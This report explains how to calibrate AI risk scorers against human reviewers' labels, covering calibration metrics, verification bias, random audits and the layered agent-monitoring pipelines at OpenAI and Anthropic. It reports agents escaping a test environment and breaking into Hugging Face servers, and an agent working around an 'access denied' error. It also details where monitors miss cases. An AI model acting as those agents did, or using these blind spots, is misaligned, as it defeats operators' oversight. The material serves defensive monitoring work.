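# Calibrating AI risk scorers with human reviewers' labels

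## Risk scores, labels and what calibration means

A risk scorer is software that gives each output or action of an AI system a number for how likely it is to be harmful. Operators of large language models use risk scorers because nobody can read everything a popular model writes, or check every command that an AI agent (a model that acts through tools such as a file system or a web browser) is about to run. People can read only a small part of it, so the scorer usually rates every output and flags those with high enough scores for further review. A reviewer reads each flagged output and records a verdict, called the label, and the operator uses these labels to correct the scores.

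The standard used here for correcting scores is calibration, which means, for example, that about 30% of outputs with a score of 0.3 should turn out to be harmful. Many scorers are poorly calibrated, partly because of how they produce their scores.

### Where the score comes from

The cheapest kind of scorer is a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations, which are the lists of numbers that the model computes internally as it processes text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest version takes the activation vector x at each of the n tokens (words or pieces of words) in a prompt, multiplies it by a learned weight vector w, averages the results and adds a constant b:

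score = σ( (w·x₁ + … + w·xₙ)/n + b )

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The monitored model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, put it at about a million times less than running a second language model as a monitor. But averaging over tokens can miss a short dangerous passage in a long harmless one. When Kramár and colleagues placed attacks in very long prompts, this probe, the simplest kind, missed 99% of them, and they had to design other ways of pooling the tokens.

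A safety classifier, or guard model, is usually a language model trained further on examples labelled safe or unsafe. It answers with a single word, "safe" or "unsafe". In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) turn this answer into a score by exponentiating the raw values that the model assigns to the two words as its next token, then dividing each result by their sum. The score lies between 0 and 1 and looks like a probability, but the procedure does not ensure that it matches how often text with that score is harmful. They excluded commercial moderation services from the study because those services' scores cannot simply be read as probabilities.

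Another option is to prompt a general-purpose language model to judge the text, which requires no training. McKenzie and colleagues gave the model two possible continuations, one calling the conversation high-stakes and the other low-stakes, and compared the probabilities it assigned to them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) instead prompts its guard for a whole number from 0 to 100, and there is no particular reason to expect actions rated 70 to be harmful 70% of the time. Some designs use two scorers in sequence, starting with the one that needs less compute. Kramár and colleagues used a probe for the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8% of prompts, to a prompted model. The combination made fewer errors than either scorer alone, though the error bars are wide.

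The remaining kind of score is a weighted sum of named features. In *SafetyAnalyst*, by Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), a language model lists who could gain or suffer if a chatbot complied with a request, and how likely, severe and immediate each effect would be. A formula then adds up the effects using 28 readable weights, fitted to 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts. *NEXUS*, by Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026), scores an agent's plan from nine features, such as its length and whether it contains irreversible steps. In *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026), a language model grades add-on skills for agents from 0 to 3 on five kinds of risk, and a formula with hand-chosen weights combines the grades into a score from 0 to 10. A skill that scores 7 counts as malicious, but the score is not a 70% probability.

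### A month of traffic

From here on, this report uses an invented example in which an AI system produces 1,000,000 outputs in one month, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its risk scorer flags 2,000 outputs, and 600 of those are harmful.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 600 | 1,400 | 2,000 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 997,600 | 998,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

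The base rate, the share of all outputs that are harmful, is 0.1%. Precision, the share of flagged outputs that are harmful, is 600/2,000 = 30%. Sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs that the scorer judges correctly, here 600/1,000 = 60%. Specificity is the share of harmless outputs that it judges correctly, here 997,600/999,000, or about 99.86%. Reviewers also have a sensitivity and a specificity. If reviewers read every flagged output and make no mistakes, a real operator knows the first row of the table. The operator won't know about the 400 harmful outputs in the second row unless someone also reads outputs that the scorer didn't flag.

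Accuracy is a poor guide at such a low base rate. The scorer is correct on 99.82% of outputs, but a scorer that never flagged anything would be correct on 99.9%. A similar problem appears in *ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which tested ways of predicting from the very start of a response whether the whole response will be harmful. On one benchmark, its probe and an ordinary text classifier both reached 98.94% accuracy, but the probe had an F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, of 83.06, and the classifier had 49.73. These figures are consistent with a test set of 94 responses, only one of them harmful, where the probe caught the harmful response but raised one false alarm, and the classifier missed it.

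Precision also changes with the base rate, even if the scorer stays the same. A scorer with the sensitivity and specificity above would have a precision of 99.8% instead of 30% on a test set that is half harmful and half harmless. Evenly split test sets are common, and McKenzie and colleagues used one. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained their detectors on about 70,000 prompts, split evenly between attempts to get help with bioweapons and harmless requests, although they assumed that harmful prompts are a negligible fraction of real traffic.

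The same problem affects the scores themselves. Suppose a scorer is perfectly calibrated on a test set in which half the outputs are harmful, and is then used on the invented month's traffic, where the odds of harm are 1 to 999 instead of 1 to 1. By Bayes' rule, every output's odds of being harmful shrink by a factor of 999, so an output with a score of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) has less than a 1% chance of being harmful. An output would need a score of 0.999 to have a 50% chance.

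### Calibration and discrimination

A scorer is calibrated if P(harmful | score = s) = s for every score s that it gives. For example, 30% of the outputs that it scores 0.3 should be harmful. Discrimination is how well the scorer ranks harmful outputs above harmless ones. A scorer can have perfect calibration and very poor discrimination, or the reverse.

Two scorers rate the same 100 outputs, 10 of which are harmful. Scorer A gives 0.9 to every harmful output and 0.6 to every harmless one. It ranks the outputs perfectly but is miscalibrated, since none of the outputs it scores 0.6 are harmful. Scorer B gives 0.1 to all 100. It is calibrated, because exactly 10% of them are harmful, but it doesn't help find the harmful ones. B's fault is more serious if labels are available, because recalibration can fix only A. A recalibration map is a function, fitted to labels, that turns raw scores into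 probabilities. It can send 0.9 to 1 and 0.6 to 0, which makes A's scores perfect. B gives every output the same score, so no function of that score can separate the harmful outputs from the rest.

Real scorers show milder forms of A's problem. Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on 12 public datasets and found most of them overconfident, with most predictions made at a confidence of 90% or more. On a set of jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), the guard model WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% but an average gap of 34.9 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3Guard ranked unsafe text best on average but had an average calibration error of 0.1384, against 0.0875 for their own LLaDA-Guard, which ranked slightly worse. The comparison comes from LLaDA-Guard's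 makers and uses benchmarks whose base rates are far from those of ordinary traffic, so the exact figures may not carry over, but it seems safe to say that a scorer can rank well without being well calibrated.

### Measuring calibration

The most direct way to check calibration is with a reliability diagram. It groups outputs into bins by score, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and plots the share of harmful outputs in each bin against the bin's mean score. If the scorer is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean the scores are too high, and points above it mean they are too low. The points for McKenzie and colleagues' probes were mostly above the diagonal, so the probes understated the stakes, at least relative to the labels, which came from another language model, GPT-4o.

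Expected calibration error (ECE) boils the picture down to one number:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of all outputs in the bin) × |share harmful − mean score|

*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) uses this form. Liu et al. and Lek et al. use a variant that compares the model's confidence in its verdict, harmful or not, with how often the verdict is right. This variant can miss errors. For example, half the outputs might score 0.9, with 80% of them harmful, and the other half 0.1, with none harmful. The model is then 90% confident in every verdict, and 90% of its verdicts are right, so the variant gives an error of zero, while the form above gives 0.1.

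The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean of (score − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a harmless one, and lower is better. Scorer A gets (10 × 0.1² + 90 × 0.6²)/100 = 0.325, and the useless scorer B gets (10 × 0.9² + 90 × 0.1²)/100 = 0.09. Their ECEs are 0.55 and 0. The Brier score rewards good ranking as well as calibration, which is why *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) warns against using it as a measure of calibration in absolute terms. Scorer A ranks the outputs perfectly but still gets the worse Brier score because it is so poorly calibrated.

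Both measures average over all outputs, and at a base rate of 0.1% nearly all outputs are harmless and have scores near zero. For the sake of a calculation, give every unflagged output in the invented month a score of 0.0004, which is about right (400 in 998,000). Then compare three ways of scoring the month:

| Scores | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for flagged outputs, 0.0004 for the rest | 0.0012 | 0.00154 |
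| 0.3 for flagged outputs, 0.0004 for the rest | below 0.00001 | 0.00082 |
| 0.001 for every output | 0 | 0.00100 |

In the first row, each flagged output has a score three times too high, yet the ECE is only 0.0012 because flagged outputs make up 0.2% of the traffic (0.002 × 0.6 = 0.0012). Compared with benchmark ECEs of 0.1, that looks excellent. The Brier score ranks the rows sensibly, but its values differ only in the fourth decimal place. *TCE* (2023) reports the same problem with ECE on real imbalanced datasets, where most predictions fell into a single bin and ECE became little more than a comparison of the overall average score with the overall base rate.

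The available remedies are all partial. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists versions of ECE that stop the many small probabilities from dominating the average, but they require choosing more settings, and one of them ignores part of the data. Lek and colleagues report separately how often a model is wrong with a confidence above 90%. Computing the Brier score over harmful outputs alone doesn't work because, as *Reviving Threshold-Moving* (2016) points out, a scorer that gave every output a 1 would then look perfect. The simplest remedy is probably to draw a separate reliability diagram for the flagged outputs and show the number of labels in each bin. These counts matter because there are few harmful outputs, and *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) notes that a huge dataset with very few cases of the rare class is in effect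 a small sample.

A scorer can also do well on measures of ranking but poorly at low false-alarm rates. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random harmful output gets a higher score than a random harmless one. The best probes of McKenzie and colleagues had an AUROC of about 0.92, but with the threshold set to flag 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones. In the invented month, similar performance would produce some 10,400 flags, of which 430 would be harmful outputs, a precision of about 4%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore used a version of AUROC that concentrates on false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%.

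### Which uses need a probability

Calibration matters most clearly when an operator sets a threshold by weighing the losses from two kinds of error. Let p be the probability that an output is harmful, M the loss from letting a harmful output through and F the loss from stopping a harmless one. The expected loss is p × M if the output is let through and (1 − p) × F if it is stopped, so stopping it is better when p is above F/(F + M). If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 0.5. An operator using a scorer that gives 0.9 to the 2,000 flagged outputs would then stop all of them, including 1,400 harmless ones, although the true probability of 0.3 is below the threshold. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 0.2 and stopping them is the right decision.

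After a correction fitted to labels, Hossain and colleagues' risk score had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.013 on a small synthetic benchmark. They use cut-offs of 0.75 and 0.70 on the score to choose between blocking an agent's plan, asking the user and letting the plan run. In their tests, moving the cut-offs changed which intervention a plan received but not how many unsafe plans the system caught, because fixed rules caught most of them.

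A threshold can be chosen without calibrating the scores. Kramár and colleagues tried thresholds on labelled test prompts and kept the one with the lowest weighted error, giving false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, missed attacks 5 and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. This works for any score that ranks well, but the threshold is only as good as the match between the test prompts and real traffic, and the search has to be run again if the weights change.

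Estimating how much harm gets through from the scores alone requires calibrated scores. If the scores are calibrated, their sum over the unflagged outputs is the expected number of harmful outputs among them. For 998,000 unflagged outputs with scores averaging 0.0004, that is about 400. If the scorer had given each of those outputs 0.001 instead, the estimate would be 998, about two and a half times too high. A reliability diagram with ordinary bins would not show this error.

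Comparing or combining scores from two scorers also requires 0.7 to mean the same thing on both. McKenzie and colleagues averaged the scores of a probe and a language model, and note that this assumes comparable scales. To find cases where the probe was unsure, they took scores near its median instead of near 0.5, because its calibration was imperfect.

A reviewer who works through a queue from the top needs only the order of the scores. Any strictly increasing change to the scores keeps that order, so a reviewer with time for 500 of the 2,000 flagged outputs reads the same 500 whether the top score is 0.9 or 0.3. Ranking is the sensible use of the risk score for AI agents in *AgentRiskBOM* (2026). That score and a second one with different weights ordered the agents fairly similarly (a rank correlation of 0.73), but they agreed on the verbal grade, such as "moderate" or "high", only 46%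 of the time. The paper recommends the score for triage and advises against automatic certification. However, the order doesn't show whether the 501st output is worth a reviewer's time, which depends on how likely that output is to be harmful.

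## Which outputs reach a reviewer

A reviewer who works through a queue of flagged outputs labels only what the scorer has already rated as risky, so the scores determine most of the evidence that the operator later uses to correct them. In the invented month, the 2,000 labels from the queue give the precision of 30% but no direct information about misses. A scorer that missed 4,000 harmful outputs instead of 400 could produce the same queue and the same labels, but its sensitivity would be 13% instead of 60%.

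The problem gets worse if the operator refits the scorer to these labels alone. A kind of harm that scores low never enters the queue, so it never gets a label that could raise its score in the next round of fitting. Removing monitoring rules can have a similar effect. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied hazard-analysis methods from other safety-critical industries to the coding agents inside a generic AI company. Help Net Security's article on their analysis, *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code*, lists several everyday decisions that reduce the safety margin, including trimming monitoring rules that have never flagged anything real. Such a rule may be useless, or it may cover something rare. Once it is removed, the outputs it would have flagged go unread, like most outputs, so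 no label from the queue can show that removing it was a mistake.

### Verification bias and selective labels

Medical statisticians call this problem verification bias, and Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction for it in 1983. Typically, doctors give many patients a cheap test, then send mostly those who test positive for an expensive procedure that determines whether they are ill. If researchers compute the test's accuracy from the verified patients alone, they overestimate its sensitivity and underestimate its specificity.

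The distortion can be large. Suppose reviewers in the invented month read all 2,000 flagged outputs and a random sample of 1,000 unflagged ones. On average, 0.4 of the 1,000 sampled outputs would be harmful. Treating all 3,000 labels as one ordinary sample gives a sensitivity of 600/600.4, or 99.9%, and a specificity of 999.6/2,399.6, or 42%. The true values are 60% and 99.86%.

Begg and Greenes's correction estimates the rate of illness among verified positives and among verified negatives, then applies each rate to everyone with that test result. Here, 30% of 2,000 and, on average, 0.04% of 998,000 give back the 600 and the 400. The correction assumes that, among patients with the same test result and the same recorded characteristics, ill patients were no more likely than healthy ones to get the second procedure. Choosing cases at random guarantees this, but waiting for complaints doesn't,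 because people complain about the outputs that went wrong.

Machine learning researchers usually call this the selective labels problem, a name from a 2017 paper by Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. Their main example is bail. A court learns whether a defendant would skip trial only if the judge releases that defendant, so nobody can check predictions about defendants kept in jail. Judges may also react to things that are not in the file, in which case released and jailed defendants with identical files are not alike.

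Courts lack outcomes for the defendants they jailed as dangerous, whereas AI operators lack labels for the outputs that looked safe. Nobody can find out what a jailed defendant would have done, but a reviewer can still read an unflagged output if the operator has kept it. The main obstacles are cost and privacy. Anthropic writes on its Alignment Science blog that having people read traffic that classifiers did not flag raises potential privacy concerns and is impractical at the scale of modern deployments.

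### Reviewing flagged outputs only

Reading the queue of flagged outputs is the most efficient way for reviewers to find harmful ones, because three in ten flagged outputs are harmful, compared with about one in 2,500 of the rest. Reviewers' labels on the flagged outputs give the scorer's precision, overall and for each range of scores above the threshold, which is enough to draw the part of a reliability diagram above the threshold.

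Reviewers' labels show what would happen if the operator raised the threshold for review. If only 50 of the 1,000 lowest-scoring flagged outputs are harmful, raising the threshold above their scores would halve the queue but miss those 50. It is harder to decide whether to lower the threshold, because nobody has labelled the outputs just below it.

Reviewing flagged outputs can show which of two scorers misses more harmful outputs, and the ratio of their sensitivities, but not either sensitivity itself. Suppose a second scorer runs on the same traffic, and people review everything that either scorer flags. The original scorer catches 600 harmful outputs and the second catches 450. The total number of harmful outputs, T, is unknown, but the ratio of the second scorer's sensitivity to the original's is (450/T)/(600/T) = 0.75 whatever T is.

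All this assumes that reviewers read the whole queue or a random sample of it. If they have time for only 500 of the 2,000 outputs and read the highest-scoring ones, probably more than 30% of those will be harmful, so that share can't be used as an estimate of the scorer's precision. A random 500 would give an estimate with a standard error of about two percentage points, but reviewers would find fewer harmful outputs.

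### Random audits and inverse-probability weights

A random audit, in which reviewers label a random sample of the outputs that the scorer did not flag, is the direct way to estimate misses. To combine these labels with those from the queue, the operator has to account for the different chances of review, since a flagged output was certain to be reviewed and an unflagged one was very unlikely to be.

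Let yᵢ be 1 if output i is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, and let πᵢ be the probability that the operator selects output i for review. The estimated number of harmful outputs is

T = sum over reviewed outputs of yᵢ/πᵢ

This is inverse-probability weighting. If the operator audits 1,000 of 998,000 unflagged outputs at random, πᵢ is 1/998 for each, so an output counts 998 times if it is in the sample and zero times if it isn't. On average it counts (1/998) × 998 = 1 time. The same is true of every output, so over many possible draws T averages out to the true number, however uneven the selection. The operator only has to know every πᵢ and make sure that none is zero.

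This weighting adds variance to the estimate. If the operator selects each output independently with probability πᵢ, a harmful output contributes 1/πᵢ when selected and 0 otherwise. The mean of its squared contribution is 1/πᵢ, and subtracting the square of its mean, which is 1, leaves a variance of 1/πᵢ − 1. The 600 harmful outputs in the queue have πᵢ = 1 and add no variance. Each of the 400 missed ones adds 997, for a total of 398,800. The estimate of 400 misses therefore has a standard error of about 632, the square root of that total.

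In practice the estimate is never anywhere near 400. It can only be a multiple of 998:

| Harmful outputs found in 1,000 audits | Chance of this result | Estimated misses | Estimated sensitivity | Lowest plausible sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 0 | 100% | 17% |
| 1 | 27% | 998 | 38% | 11% |
| 2 | 5% | 1,996 | 23% | 9% |

The audit expects 0.4 harmful outputs, and about two times in three it finds none. The last column shows how little that result rules out. If a share p of the unflagged outputs is harmful, the chance of finding none in n random audits is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np). This drops to 5% when np equals ln 20, which is about 3. At the usual 95% level, n audits without a harmful output therefore rule out only rates above about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. With n = 1,000 the limit is 0.3%, which allows about 3,000 missed outputs in the month,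 so the share of harmful outputs caught could be as low as 600/3,600, or 17%. The rows for one and two harmful outputs use the corresponding limits, about 4.7/n and 6.3/n.

A clean audit of this size could therefore come from a scorer that catches nearly everything or from one that catches only a sixth. It also can't confirm the estimate of 400 misses from adding up calibrated scores, because 1,000 audits can hardly distinguish that number from 1,000 or 2,000.

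Larger audits improve the sensitivity estimate slowly. Finding about 10 of the missed outputs requires auditing about 25,000 outputs, more than twelve times as many as are in the flagged queue. An audit that found exactly 10 would put sensitivity at 60%, with a lower limit of 47%. The weights also magnify reviewers' mistakes. In the audit of 1,000, wrongly labeling one harmless output as harmful adds 998 misses that don't exist to the estimate.

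### Sampling by score band

An operator can split the unflagged outputs into bands by score and sample the higher-scoring bands at a higher rate. Suppose that the 18,000 unflagged outputs with the highest scores contain 300 of the 400 misses, and the other 980,000 contain 100. Reviewers read 500 from each band. In the upper band they expect to find about eight harmful outputs, each counted 36 times because they read one output in 36. The estimate of misses in that band has a standard error of about 100, which is precise enough to help decide whether to lower the threshold. Labels from several such bands also add points to the reliability diagram below the threshold, where flagged outputs can't supply any.

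The audit is weakest in the lower band, where each audited output represents 1,960 outputs and there is a 95% chance that reviewers find no misses. The standard error for all misses together is about 450, better than the plain audit's 632. But when reviewers find no misses in the lower band, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.6% harmful, or 5,880 outputs. The guarantee for the outputs that look safest is therefore weaker than before.

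How to divide the reviews depends on what the operator wants to know. If it is the total number of misses, the usual formula is to sample each band in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its labels. That would send about 810 of the 1,000 audits to the lower band, and the estimated total would have a standard error of about 390. The lower band gets most of the audits because it is more than fifty times as large, even though three quarters of the misses are in the upper band. To apply the formula, the operator would have to guess the harm rates before the audit.

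### Picking the least certain cases

Another option is to send reviewers the outputs the scorer is least sure about, those with scores near 0.5 or near the threshold. Machine-learning researchers call this uncertainty sampling and use it to improve a classifier with as few labels as possible, since a label on a borderline case usually moves the decision boundary more than another label on an obvious one.

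Sending reviewers only the most borderline outputs is a poor way to measure anything. If the operator always picks the 1,000 most borderline outputs, the labels show what share of those 1,000 is harmful. Every other output has a selection probability of zero, and weighting the labels can't correct for that. The method is most likely to miss confident mistakes, because a harmful output with a score of 0.0001 would be among the last to reach a reviewer. It also uses the scorer's own scores to find the uncertain cases, so miscalibration distorts the selection.

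The defect is fairly easy to repair. The operator can draw outputs at random, with a high probability for borderline ones and a small one, say 1 in 2,000, for everything else, and record each probability at the time of the draw. The operator can then use the labels for training and, by weighting each one by the inverse of its recorded probability, for estimation. The weights on the safest-looking outputs are still huge, so rare events remain hard to estimate, but every output has some chance of being reviewed.

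Developers can also find failures without using the risk score. OpenAI's alignment blog describes a method in which reasoning models search users' reactions for signs that a model did something wrong, even when the users hadn't noticed. This could find harmful outputs that the scorer rates as safe. It can't replace a random audit, because nobody knows how likely a given failure is to provoke a visible reaction, and many harmful outputs may please the user who asked for them.

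### Review at OpenAI

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published on 29 October 2026, describes a monitoring system with four layers, numbered 0 to 3. OpenAI expanded the system after its agents escaped a test environment in July and broke into servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Layer 0 consists of activation probes. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI has set them to catch as many possible risks as they can, even though this causes false alarms. Whatever they flag goes to layer 1, an AI reviewer that checks the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations.

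Suspicious cases then go to layer 2, an investigative agent that can read the monitored agent's transcripts at length and run code in isolation. OpenAI uses one kind of investigator for security incidents and another for behaviour worth studying. For sensitive workloads, layer 3 compares the transcripts with network logs and other outside evidence, and a security investigator decides whether to alert a person. For workloads without layer 3, the layer 2 security investigator can alert people directly.

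OpenAI also sends layer 1 a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), the company says it does this because it is still evaluating whether the probes detect unknown forms of misalignment. Random audits are meant to test this, and at 5% each sampled output has a weight of only 20. In the invented month, the audit would cover 49,900 unflagged outputs, including about 20 of the 400 misses, and the standard error of the estimate would be 87 instead of 632.

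But the reader at layer 1 is a model, so the sample measures the probes against the model reviewer and not against people. Suppose the model reviewer recognises only 12 of those 20 harmful outputs. The estimate is then 240 misses, and the probes' sensitivity appears to be 71% instead of 60%. Suppose it also wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless outputs, or about 50. With weights of 20, those add 1,000 nonexistent misses to the estimate. People could remove the false alarms by reading only the 62 flagged outputs. To find the eight harmful outputs that the model reviewer missed, they would also have to read some of the outputs it had passed as safe.

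Two kinds of workload skip the probes and go straight to the model reviewer: frontier reinforcement learning runs, in which OpenAI trains its most advanced models by trial and reward, and internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent. NDTV Profit attributes this to the probes' sensitivity. Skipping the probes removes one stage of selection, since a low probe score can't keep anything from reaching layer 1. If OpenAI also ran the probes on this traffic without acting on their scores, it could compare them with the model reviewer on every case instead of one in twenty.

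Human labels are scarcer still for external traffic. OpenAI does not routinely send flagged cases from external use to human reviewers, so most human labels come from internal use. A scorer corrected with those labels may not be calibrated for customers' use.

Outputs with no chance of being selected for review are also a practical problem. Diario TI reports that the Hugging Face incident began in internal cybersecurity evaluations where OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors. Reviewers could not have found it by auditing the monitored traffic, however much of it they sampled. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now monitors frontier models in most internal and external deployment settings, including all internal deployments that use tools.

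Few cases reached people in an earlier version of the system. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking covered tens of millions of internal coding trajectories (records of everything an agent did in a session) over five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts and went to human reviewers, and many of those came from staff deliberately testing the system. That is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues infer the same range from OpenAI's reporting in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). At these rates, the invented month would produce between 10 and 100 cases for review instead of 2,000.

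No real conversation set off an alert at the highest severity level, but this count includes only what the monitor flagged, so it would exclude any serious misbehaviour the monitor didn't recognise. The rule of three requires correct labels on randomly drawn cases, so it can't be used here to conclude that serious misbehaviour occurs in fewer than 3 in 10 million trajectories. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure how often the monitor misses misbehaviour in open-ended real traffic.

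The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, which is one outside check on its sensitivity. However, employees and the monitor probably both catch the conspicuous cases and miss the subtle ones, so this is weaker evidence of high sensitivity than it would be if employees' reports were a random sample of all misbehaviour.

### Flag rates and review at Anthropic

The lowest flag rate with a precise published figure comes from a system that blocks requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that stop an Anthropic model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The final version flagged 0.05% of production traffic in shadow mode, where it scored traffic without blocking anything. Its predecessor had refused 0.38%. An intermediate version with two stages passed about 10% of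 traffic from a classifier that uses little compute to a more accurate one. A system can flag this much internally if a flag only leads to a second check.

A flag rate gives the length of the review queue and, if nearly all traffic is harmless, a rough ceiling on the false-alarm rate. It gives little information about misses, except that sensitivity can't exceed the flag rate divided by the base rate. A system that flagged 0.05% of the invented month's outputs would flag 500 and miss at least half of the month's 1,000 harmful outputs. Serious attempts to get help with such weapons are presumably much rarer than 1 in 1,000, so this limit may not matter for these classifiers. To look for misses, Cunningham and colleagues relied on more than 1,700 hours of attacks by hired testers instead of reviewing unflagged traffic.

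Anthropic uses a longer chain for its internal coding agents. Its February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 says that a model reviewer runs on at least 10% of code edits and commands for more than 90% of employees. The real coverage is higher because the model reviewer reads the whole trajectory up to the action. It produces around 10,000 positives a week. A second model discards common kinds of false positive, a third summarizes the rest, and a researcher reads the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week.

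Other counts differ. Help Net Security writes that people at Anthropic read roughly thirty summaries a week. Pistillo and colleagues, drawing on the company's later reports, give about 100,000 flagged transcripts and about 50 that people reviewed. The number of flags may have grown partly because Anthropic monitors more activity. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that the company extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents. In all the counts, people read a few dozen cases a week.

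Fifty labels a week would be enough for a useful estimate of precision. If 30% of flagged transcripts were truly concerning, an estimate from a random 50 would have a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, and this would be almost the same for a pool of 10,000 transcripts as for one of 100,000. But reviewers see these 50 only after automated filtering and summarising, so their labels apply only to transcripts that pass the filters. If a filter discards a harmful transcript by mistake, the labels won't show it. According to Anthropic's February report, the company had not evaluated its false-positive filter.

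In tests on cases built to be harmful, the model reviewer caught 91% of 187 synthetic trajectories with subtle attacks, and between 98% and 100% of the cases in two smaller sets from outside researchers. Tests like these avoid the rare-event problem because every case is harmful, so 187 cases are enough for a decent estimate. However, they measure sensitivity only to attacks that somebody thought of, which may be easier or harder to spot than what agents do in real traffic. A random audit is the only one of these methods that doesn't depend on guessing.

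### Where the verdicts go

The published descriptions say much more about how a case reaches a reviewer than about how the reviewer's verdict affects the scores. The last step in Anthropic's February account of its monitoring pipeline is a researcher reading the case. The account adds that investigations might lead the company to change how it trains later models, which would correct the agents and not the monitor. NDTV Profit and Diario TI mention no step in which verdicts are used to adjust OpenAI's probes or their thresholds.

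IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's reviews led it to update its safeguards and system message. After one agent tried several ways around an "access denied" error, OpenAI also rewrote the instructions that had encouraged this. Again, these are changes to what the agents do. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues explain how they set thresholds for earlier versions of their classifiers. They chose a threshold that flagged 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations and, for the low-compute first stage, one that caught the vast majority of known attacks. They did not use reviewers' verdicts on live traffic. Either company may well use human verdicts to recalibrate its monitors, but none of these accounts mentions it.

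The omission matters because companies also use flags as measurements. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that the company tracks misalignment flags during a training run and uses them to help decide whether to continue or modify the run. A steady flag count indicates steady behaviour only if the monitor's sensitivity hasn't changed. If the number of harmful outputs in the invented month doubled to 2,000 while the scorer's sensitivity fell from 60% to 30%, reviewers would still find 600 in the queue.

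## The feature evidence shown beside a flagged output

Feature evidence is the parts of the text or of the model's internal activity that raised an output's risk score. An operator can show it beside the flagged output because reviewers can't tell from a score of 0.9 alone what to look for. The dangerous part of a long transcript may be one command among thousands of lines, and a short answer may have scored high because of something harmless.

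### Highlights, word scores and written reasons

The simplest evidence is a highlighted passage. In the basic probe described earlier, token i adds w·xᵢ/n to the total, and the review screen can shade the tokens that add most with almost no extra computation. However, the shading can fall on a comma rather than the words that matter, because a model's activations at each token also carry information about the text before it. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) found that internal features related to personality traits were active on words and phrases that suggest the trait, but also on conjunctions, commas and full stops.

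Word scores work even when the operator can't see inside the scorer. The usual unit is log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the score. The crudest method deletes a word, scores the text again and records the drop. This goes wrong when words matter in combination. Suppose "bleach" and "ammonia" together raise the log-odds by 4, but neither word has any effect alone. Deleting either one lowers the log-odds by 4, so the two words appear to contribute 8 in total. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, averages a word's effect over the possible combinations of other words, and gives each word 2. An older method, LIME, deletes random sets of words from many copies of the text and fits a simple weighted sum to the resulting scores.

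Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) object in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* that methods that score individual words show which words matter but not why. If "bleach" has a high score, the risk scorer may have reacted to poisoning, to cleaning products or to chemical names in general.

A scorer that is a prompted language model can also write a reason for its score, such as "the answer explains how to produce a toxic gas". This is the easiest evidence to read and probably the least dependable. Li and colleagues, who built SafetyAnalyst, note that a language model's explanation has no reliable causal relationship to its safety verdict. The reason may describe the text accurately and still be unrelated to the score. The operator can test it by removing what the reason mentions and scoring the text again. If the score hardly changes, something else was enough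 to produce it.

### Lists of harms and benefits

SafetyAnalyst, a 2024 system that adds up a written list of harms and benefits, was an early attempt to make the stated reasons determine the verdict. It scores each harmful effect by multiplying four weights, for the kind of action, likelihood, severity and immediacy. Benefits count as negative numbers, and the system labels a request unsafe if the total is above zero.

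In one of the developers' examples, the question "Can you explain how phishing scams work?" scored −0.05, just on the safe side. The largest harm, social damage to people at risk of phishing, counted 0.21, and financial losses to individuals and to businesses counted 0.07 each. The three largest benefits, all from people learning about scams, counted −0.13 each. Someone who disagrees with the verdict can see which harms or benefits they would weigh differently. An operator with vulnerable users could raise the weight on deception.

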